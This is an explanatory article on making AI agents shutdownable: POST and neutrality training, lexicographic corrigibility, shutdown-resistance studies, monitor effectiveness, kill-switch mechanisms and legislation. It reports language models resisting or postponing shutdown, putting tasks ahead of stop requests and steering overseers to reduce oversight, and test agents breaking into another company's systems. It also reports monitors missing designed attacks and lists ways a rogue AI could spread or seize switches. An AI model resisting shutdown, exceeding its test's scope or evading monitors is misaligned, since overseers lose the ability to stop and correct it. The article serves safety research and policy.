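*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent prefers a good one-day trajectory to a bad one, and likewise for two-day trajectories, but it has no preference between any one-day trajectory and any two-day trajectory. Because its preferences are incomplete, Thornley's earlier theorem that useful agents will often care when they shut down does not apply to it.

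"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. In the real world, an action rarely fixes when the agent will shut down and instead changes the chances of it shutting down at different times. Thornley proves that under some further conditions, an agent that satisfies POST will never give anything up to change those chances, even though it would choose at random between actions that fixed different shutdown times.

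*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which tests the idea on language models, gives the example of an AI drafting a speech for a mayor. It can leave the chances of an early shutdown alone, or spend some of its time changing them, which makes the speech slightly worse:

| Option | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
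| Pay to change them | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score gives up a point to make a long run more likely, because this raises its expected score from 6 to 6.5. An agent that satisfies Thornley's condition compares the options separately for each run length. Giving up the point lowers its score from 4 to 3 in a short run and from 9 to 8 in a long one, so it doesn't try to change the chances.

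Sometimes one option is better if the agent runs for a short time and the other is better if it runs for longer. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, for these cases. The agent adds up each option's expected scores for the possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the higher total. It behaves roughly like someone who is certain they can't affect when they will die but still cares what they achieve before then.

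This rule appears to have the same fault as treating the chance of a button press as fixed. In Arbital's asteroid example, a hit is 99 per cent likely. Suppose a miss is worth 1 and a hit 0. The agent's expected score is 0.01 for a short run and 0.01 for a long one, a total of 0.02. If it arranges to be shut down early whenever the asteroid hits, every long run is worth 1 and every short run 0, a total of 1. The agent would give something up to make this arrangement, although it doesn't make the asteroid any less likely to hit.

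The agent might also build helpers that do care about staying on. One reply is that the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide them just to delay its own shutdown, so people would probably notice them. But it could still have a reason to hide helpers that raise its score within a run of a given length.

Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to obey. If the agent could resist shutdown without giving up anything it values, it would have no preference either way, so the safeguard depends on resistance always requiring it to give up at least a little.

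### A reward for varying the length

An ordinary reward for finishing tasks teaches an agent to choose whichever length pays best. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent collects coins in a small grid world, where it can press a button that delays its shutdown. It goes through the same grid many times. On run number *i*, the reward for a coin is:

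*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

- *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose.
- *k* is the number of lengths available, and *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this one.
- *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

Dividing by *m* means that an agent that collects everything it can earns no more from a long run with more valuable coins than from a short run. The first part of the formula shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. With two lengths, 32 runs and *λ* set to 0.9, an agent that collects every available coin earns about 16 in total if it always chooses the long run, and about 33 on average if it picks the length at random with equal probability.

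The agent has no memory of earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between the lengths, which would yield slightly more reward than choosing by coin toss. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward chooses each length equally often and then collects as much as possible in a run of that length.

They measure usefulness as the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They measure neutrality as the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

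An agent that is useful in this sense may still collect fewer coins overall. In the main grid, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent that always delays shutdown gets 3, while a perfectly neutral one gets 2.5 on average. Thornley expects this loss to matter less in deployment, where people would usually decide when to stop the agent and it would do its best in the time it had.

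### Results in grid worlds and language models

In the first experiments, agents with the ordinary reward learned to press the delay button almost every time. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, collected the best coin for either length, and learned about as quickly as the others. These agents were very simple, and the researchers trained and tested each one in a single grid.

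In a more complex setting, designers might not know *m*, the most an agent could achieve in the time available, so Thornley and colleagues left *m* out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 whenever the varying coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length about 89 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that even this little randomness is enough, comparing an agent that chooses randomly and then spends resources to influence its shutdown to a person who decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. Training for competence should discourage such waste in advanced agents, but the grid-world experiments did not test this prediction.

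In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs the networks had not seen. With two standard training algorithms, agents trained on the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained on the ordinary reward scored 0. The new agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from memorising those grids.

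They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids, then tested it where influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight brought a higher expected reward. A model with ordinary training did this 91 per cent of the time. One trained with the new reward did it 47 per cent of the time, which is a large improvement but far from safe.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger models and more varied questions about office tasks, such as writing a policy memo. Training offered only options with a definite length. The researchers then tested whether the models would pay to change their chances of shutdown, as in the example of the speech:

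| Measure | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likelier answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This supports Thornley's theory, because the models had not been trained on questions about chances. If their choices had merely become more random, Llama's probability of paying would have risen towards 50 per cent instead of falling to 23 per cent.

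The result is more reassuring if people set the model to always give its most likely answer, because it will then almost never give something up to influence shutdown. If answers are instead sampled according to their probabilities, and each opportunity to influence shutdown is independent, the Llama model has about a 93 per cent chance of making that sacrifice at least once in ten opportunities.

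The control tests also gave mixed results. Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, and favoured influencing it when doing so improved the score for every length, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown improved the score. It may have learned to avoid questions of shutdown altogether. That could make an agent less useful, and it would not show that the agent is neutral.

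All these language-model tests used multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how an agent would act with real power over its computers. The researchers intend neutrality as a second line of defence in case an agent learns bad goals. This would be valuable with an alien AI, because nobody would have to specify what it should want. But teaching an agent reliable neutrality might be as hard as teaching it good goals. Thornley thinks it will be easier, because neutrality is a simple condition and trainers can observe exactly how long each run lasts. Nobody has yet compared the two experimentally.

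### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi keeps complete preferences but divides the agent's utility function into five parts, in order of importance:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for a person's permission, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
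4. **Caution:** an impact penalty like the one Turner and colleagues proposed.
5. **Task reward:** how well the agent does its work, within fixed limits.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its objectives, with weights far enough apart that it never gains overall by sacrificing a higher objective for a lower one. Suppose the weights are 400, 300, 200, 100 and 1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. Waiting earns 800 more points for deference than acting does. The agent could gain at most 400 points for truthfulness, 100 for caution and 2 for the task by acting, a total of 502, so it waits.

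Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round of the off-switch game in which the person and the agent know different things. If the weights meet certain conditions, the agent's best policy is always to wait for the person's decision, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid needless impact, and then to do the task as well as these priorities allow. In the examples of Garber and colleagues, an agent with the same goal as its user could do better by bypassing her. Nayebi's agent waits even then, because its reward for deference does not depend on whether her decision will be good.

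This is an advantage when the agent might be wrong about human values. However, the proof is fairly direct once someone has specified a reward for waiting, and much of the difficulty lies in measuring the five objectives. The truthfulness score, for example, requires checking each statement against the state of the world. It also allows an agent to mislead people by choosing which true things to say.

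Deference does not ensure good results either. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average, or do good on average without being corrigible. Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to show that the five-part agent leaves people no worse off. The person has to be the vigilant one, which is a lot to ask of someone overseeing a much more intelligent system.

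A second theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and can create copies or successors. It limits the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties, if the agent has learned each objective with a small average error and plans almost perfectly. It does not cover an agent that an attacker has rewritten, and no general test can determine whether such an agent is safe.

For a single round, Nayebi gives an exact limit on what learning errors can do:

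probability of failure ≤ *C* × (planning error + 4 × largest error in the learned utility)

*C* is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, and assuming that any harmful side effect lowers the caution score by at least 0.1, *C* is about 0.13. Suppose the agent plans perfectly but has learned each objective with an error of up to 0.01. The weights magnify these errors to a total of about 10, which puts the limit above 5. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because a probability can never exceed 1. To bring the limit down to about 5 per cent, every objective would have to be accurate to 0.0001 in every situation. Raising all the weights together would not help much, because it would magnify the errors too.

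Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting enough data and generalising from it. That may be fair for a household assistant, but this unsolved problem is the hardest part of controlling a powerful alien AI, because such an AI will meet situations unlike its training data and may even cause them.

### Corrigibility as the only goal, and Hudson's transformation

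In *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, a 2024 series of essays, Max Harms argues that designers should make corrigibility an agent's only goal, because any second goal would give the agent a reason to give up some corrigibility to achieve it. The agent would aim to keep its overseers able to understand, correct and stop it, and would do other work only because they asked. Harms also hopes that an almost corrigible agent would help people find and repair its remaining faults, so that small errors in training would shrink over time.

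This would be a great advantage if it worked, but it depends on the first version being close enough. In Carey's example, a robot whose only fault was a wrong sign still refused correction. An agent with no other values would also have no reason of its own to refuse harmful orders, so its overseers would have to be both competent and well-meaning. Nayebi's proof that corrigibility and benefit are separate properties applies fully here.

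Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes the training environment instead of prescribing a goal. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes it as training an agent to plan as if it could reject any shutdown request without penalty, but to accept the request when it comes. If the agent expects a reward of 10 from its task, it still expects 10 when a request seems likely, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The safely interruptible agents of Orseau and Armstrong plan in much the same way. On this description, the agent also has no clear reason to keep its off switch working, which is the fault Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. Cullen and colleagues count Hudson's method as one of only three shutdown proposals with experimental support, alongside safe interruptibility and Thornley's proposal.

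### What developers ask of their models

The companies that train leading language models mostly state their requirements in ordinary language. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, in which it asks Claude to give very high priority, during the current period of AI development, to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may voice disagreement with a decision to stop or retrain it, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or attempts to escape. Anthropic reasons that training might give a model bad values without anybody noticing, so a model's acceptance of correction should not depend on its values being good.

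Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), models should pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. The goals they must not adopt for their own sake include self-preservation and evading shutdown.

Anthropic's priority resembles Nayebi's ranking, and OpenAI's rule has a similar aim to Thornley's neutrality. But written principles have no weights and set no limit on the probability of failure. People can only learn how well training has instilled these principles by watching what the models do.

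### Tests of shutdown, and what they measure

In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported interference rates as high as 97 per cent in some settings, though the rates varied greatly between models and instructions.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, questioned what such results meant. The models in the original tests were told both to finish their tasks and to allow shutdown. When the researchers made clear that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance went away. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more and had not been trying to survive. Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer instructions made a large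 difference, but some models still resisted shutdown when explicitly told to allow it.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) examined another source of ambiguity: whether the request is genuine. An agent that reads files and websites may come across a false instruction to stop, which it should ignore. The researchers, who include Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into records of partly finished programming work and gave models a way to check who had sent each one. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or conversations, for a total of 63,000 tests. They counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed or refused the shutdown or simply carried on working.

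Overall non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on a set of software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. Before adding the check, they had run a smaller set of tests without it. They also planted 32 false requests per model in data that the models read. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Non-compliant, with check | Non-compliant, without check | False requests obeyed, without check |
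|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

For most models, much of the apparent resistance disappeared once they could tell who was asking, which supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda. But a low rate of non-compliance is not always a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the more obedient models without the check, but it also stopped for most impostors.

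In the recorded conversations, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine, so ambiguity does not explain all of the non-compliance. Some of these responses may be harmless mistakes, since in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In others, the model gave finishing the task as its reason for not stopping. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model put the task ahead of the request. When one model received an order to stop along with a warning that its budget was running out, it treated the warning as a reason to work faster.

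Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and about half of the non-compliant responses on the software repairs gave no reason. The main reasons Biyani and colleagues report concern the task or the request, not the model's own survival. This is only partly reassuring, because in the chess and coffee examples the goal of finishing the task was enough to make the machine resist shutdown.

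## Emergency shutdown of deployed AI systems

An emergency shutdown mechanism, often called a kill switch, stops a deployed AI system from outside. It cuts off something the system needs, such as its processors or network connection, so it does not depend on the model accepting shutdown. Refineries and chemical plants similarly have separate safety systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Unlike refinery engineers, however, people facing a dangerous AI may not know which process to halt or where it is running.

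### Where people can stop a running system

Most people use a commercial language model over the internet. Their software sends a request to a data centre, where chips running a copy of the model calculate the answer. If the model is working as an agent, a program called a harness passes its commands to tools such as a web browser and returns the results. People can break this chain at several points. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call these points intervention levels. They note that whoever controls the switch at a given level may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. The main options are:

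| Level | Who usually holds the switch | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account access | The company offering the model | Suspend one user | Close the service to everyone | All customers' work with the model |
| Software | The company running the model or agent | End one session or cancel one agent's passwords | Stop the model from answering any request | Every product built on the model |
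| Network | Cloud companies and internet providers | Block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Unrelated traffic between them |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands of chips | Other programs on those chips |
| Power | The data-centre operator or electricity supplier | Switch off one rack of computers | Cut power to the building | Everything in the building |

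Suppose an agent runs on 8 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. Disconnecting those 8 stops the agent and little else. Cutting the building's power also stops the other 99,992, some of which may be working for hospitals or banks. But operators can disconnect only those 8 chips if they know which ones they are, and the less they know about an incident, the more they have to shut down to be sure of ending it.

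Feldgoise and colleagues therefore argue that different incidents need different switches. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the company can restrict that person's access or block the harness. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, people may need several broader measures at once, and the organisations that control those measures would have to coordinate.

Some companies already sell off switches for AI agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but an agent that obtained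 others elsewhere could still use them.

### Copies, open weights and stolen switches

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run another copy. Companies run many copies at once and keep some in reserve so that a broken server doesn't interrupt the service, which means there is no single plug to pull, as Axios puts it. A company can stop all the copies on its own servers fairly easily because it controls the software that starts them, but copies elsewhere are much harder to stop.

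Suppose people have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each copy of an AI, independently of the others. With 1,000 copies, the chance of stopping them all is only about 1 in 23,000. If a single surviving copy could double its numbers every hour, there would be more than 1,000 again after ten hours. It would have to buy, rent or steal the chips to do so, which would give people more chances to notice.

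Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer can close its own service and remove the weights from its website, but neither step affects copies that other people already have. Stopping those copies requires the cooperation of whoever runs them, or of their cloud company, network provider or electricity supplier. The same is true if somebody steals weights that a developer has kept secret.

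A powerful switch also attracts attackers. A criminal or a hostile government that gained control of it could turn off AI services that people depend on. A rogue AI could use the switch to disable the AI systems guarding against it.

Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes misuse harder, but it can delay a real emergency stop. If each of three officials is available within half an hour 90 per cent of the time, and their absences are unconnected, all three are available only 73 per cent of the time. At least two are available 97 per cent of the time. Letting any two of the three order a shutdown would therefore be much more reliable than requiring all three, and one corrupt official still couldn't order it alone.

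### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating license". A chip could, for example, check a digitally signed licence that expires every week, and stop if nobody had renewed it. This would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. It would also be slow, because a chip could run for up to seven days after the authorities decided not to renew its licence, or three and a half days on average if renewal dates were spread evenly over the week. A faster stop would require a way to send the chip an immediate order, which would give attackers another way to attack it.

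*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several controls for data centres, including kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between chips to make it harder to combine thousands of them into one large system. The paper also calls for rules that determine which data centres need monitoring, based on their computing capacity. Finally, it calls for measurable levels of AI ability, such as the ability to replicate without help, that would trigger a halt to development.

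The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objects that such controls could be expensive for American chipmakers and raise computing costs worldwide. Customers at home and abroad would also worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computers. The think tank points out that American politicians would be outraged if a foreign government wanted the same power over chips in the United States. This objection is strong against a switch held by one country, but weaker against one that several countries control jointly.

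Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objects to built-in kill switches mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it said that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because they would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme to give the government access to encrypted calls, in which researchers found security flaws. Nvidia does not object to optional software that lets customers disable their own equipment, but such software would not help if the customer were the problem or if an AI had taken over the customer's computers.

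Nvidia's warning deserves weight, even though the company has a commercial interest in the question. An AI could keep its own chips running if it could forge licences, and could stop everyone else's if it could block renewals. CNAS accepts that today's versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks, and says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every such chip. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts depend on the same kind of cooperation.

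The immediate debate in Congress is about who may buy chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Such controls might keep chips away from a hostile buyer, but they do not stop an AI system that is already running.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company was testing their cyber capabilities at the time. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* says they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable one that it had not yet released. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from August 2026, and press coverage give this order of events:

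- **11–13 July:** the agents carried out the attack.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced this publicly.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents because it was running the test, but it did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face could defend its own computers but could not shut down another company's agents. For nine days after the attack began, a government with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to give the order to.

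METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Identifying those 700 would have taken time, but OpenAI could have stopped all 1,200 with little disruption to anyone else because they were part of an internal test. A broad shutdown would be much harder to justify if the agents were working for thousands of customers.

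An exercise at the American research organisation RAND pointed to the same problem. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior national-security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape the response of other countries. Feldgoise and colleagues turn this into questions that officials should answer before ordering a shutdown:

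- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will stop it?
- Who controls the means of doing this, and how can officials reach them?
- How will they check that it has worked?

According to Axios, OpenAI has since introduced an AI monitor that reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the intrusion, but it is easier to design a monitor for a known attack than for a new one.

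Anthropic's published tests are less encouraging. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes running the company's monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught 8 attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. But a capable AI trying to avoid detection would also choose its methods carefully. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

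OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This would save the 30 minutes, but every false alarm would then stop legitimate work. With a million sessions a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms daily. Monitors that read an AI's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being understandable and honest, which could be the weakest part of the mechanism with an alien AI. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, warns that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

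### When a rogue AI has spread around the world

Late detection matters most if the AI can copy itself in the meantime. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread across the world, can survive without human maintenance, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice. That scope excludes local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre.

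One extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much equipment would fail until someone tries it. A windowless metal building, for example, partly shields the equipment inside by weakening the pulse tenfold.

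The attack might do more harm to people than to the AI, because it could destroy the power and communications they would need to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, it might recover first. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Another possibility is to shut down the internet, to keep the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. The internet has few central points of failure, and each way of attacking it has limits:

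- **Routing:** networks tell one another which paths data can take. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other paths.
- **Names:** the domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this option more practicable. However, stored copies of the directory would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
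- **Physical connections:** there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

None of these steps would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to help them coordinate. They would also lose services that depend on the internet, including parts of the financial system, traffic control and public safety.

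Vermeer also considers fighting the rogue AI with other software. Programs he calls digital vermin would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Hunter/killer AI would instead find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to break into computers and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. A built-in kill switch would let people stop the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

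If people restrict a hunter/killer AI enough to keep control of it, it may lose to a rogue AI without such restrictions. If they give it more freedom, it may go rogue too. The hunter/killer AI would have an important advantage, because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

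Vermeer concludes that no existing option is likely to be reliable, and that countries should plan joint responses in advance and concentrate on prevention. The study is preliminary and barely addresses less extreme cases. Its assumptions rule out the switches most likely to work, local ones that people could use before an AI had spread. He says that cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if people can identify specific targets.

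### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to use these controls after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order because the government would not have its own switch, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

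The secretary could act after deciding that one of these incidents had occurred outside testing:

- Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

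The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving services to an earlier version. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, so a shutdown would not delete the AI. Investigators could then study what went wrong, but somebody could also steal or restart the model.

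A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but the request to the secretary would not suspend the order. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, which would earn $500 million a year from its system. A company earning $40 billion a year would take in about $110 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a while than to close its service. The government could also go to court to enforce the order.

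### Would it have covered Hugging Face?

The bill covers an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's limits may exclude the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face intrusion. That intrusion involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and it began in an internal test, whereas the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

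The government could argue that the test exception no longer applied once the agents reached another company's computers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's real systems were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The question is also less clear because the episode involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model, which might fall under different rules. Congress could settle the matter by stating that the exception ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

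The bill would not have solved the attribution problem either. It gives companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so under this rule its report could have arrived as late as 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

Open weights are another likely gap, because a developer that only publishes a model's weights may never earn $500 million from offering it as a service. The secretary must consider how companies make weights available when revising the definitions each year, but the bill cannot give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

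### Sponsors and critics

Rep. Ted Lieu calls the bill "a common sense idea", and his office published statements from its supporters. One supporter argues that no law guarantees that companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another expects the bill to help the industry, because companies that can monitor and stop their agents will be able to release them sooner and use them for more important work.

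*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes giving governments switches too. It argues that a developer who notices a serious fault in another company's AI might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator might also have to stop several companies' systems at once. Government switches would make shutdown faster, but a switch connected to several companies would also be a more valuable target for attackers.

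Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, says that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clear about who may issue an order but much vaguer about when, because many ordinary faults, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, could count as pursuing an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement should prevent a complete shutdown over something so minor, but the secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

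### Other laws and proposals

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could act before harm occurred, but because the power applies to development, it seems better suited to unreleased models. The bill would also require audits by independent organisations. A separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would ask the government's standards institute for ways to find AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. These methods would help identify which agents to stop, which a shutdown power does not do by itself.

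California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so new duties for companies would generally require legislation or existing agency powers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing some new obligations on AI developers, but in November Trahan proposed changes that would preserve state laws offering more protection.

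Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, once the Act's rules for such systems apply. High-risk uses include some in employment, education and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because cutting the power may be dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight. Article 14 does not itself give officials the power to order an emergency shutdown, and a stop button on one product would not stop other copies of the same model.

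| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the system | The company, on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend development | The people overseeing the system |
| When | After a covered incident | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | When they judge it necessary |
| What it covers | Very large commercial systems offered to outsiders | AI developers, with duties that depend on revenue and resources | High-risk systems |
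| Status in early December 2026 | Before a House committee | Introduced, with changes under discussion | Law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which the bill would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but AP expects them to have difficulty passing AI laws, partly because President Trump opposes measures that might hold the industry back. In September, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors.

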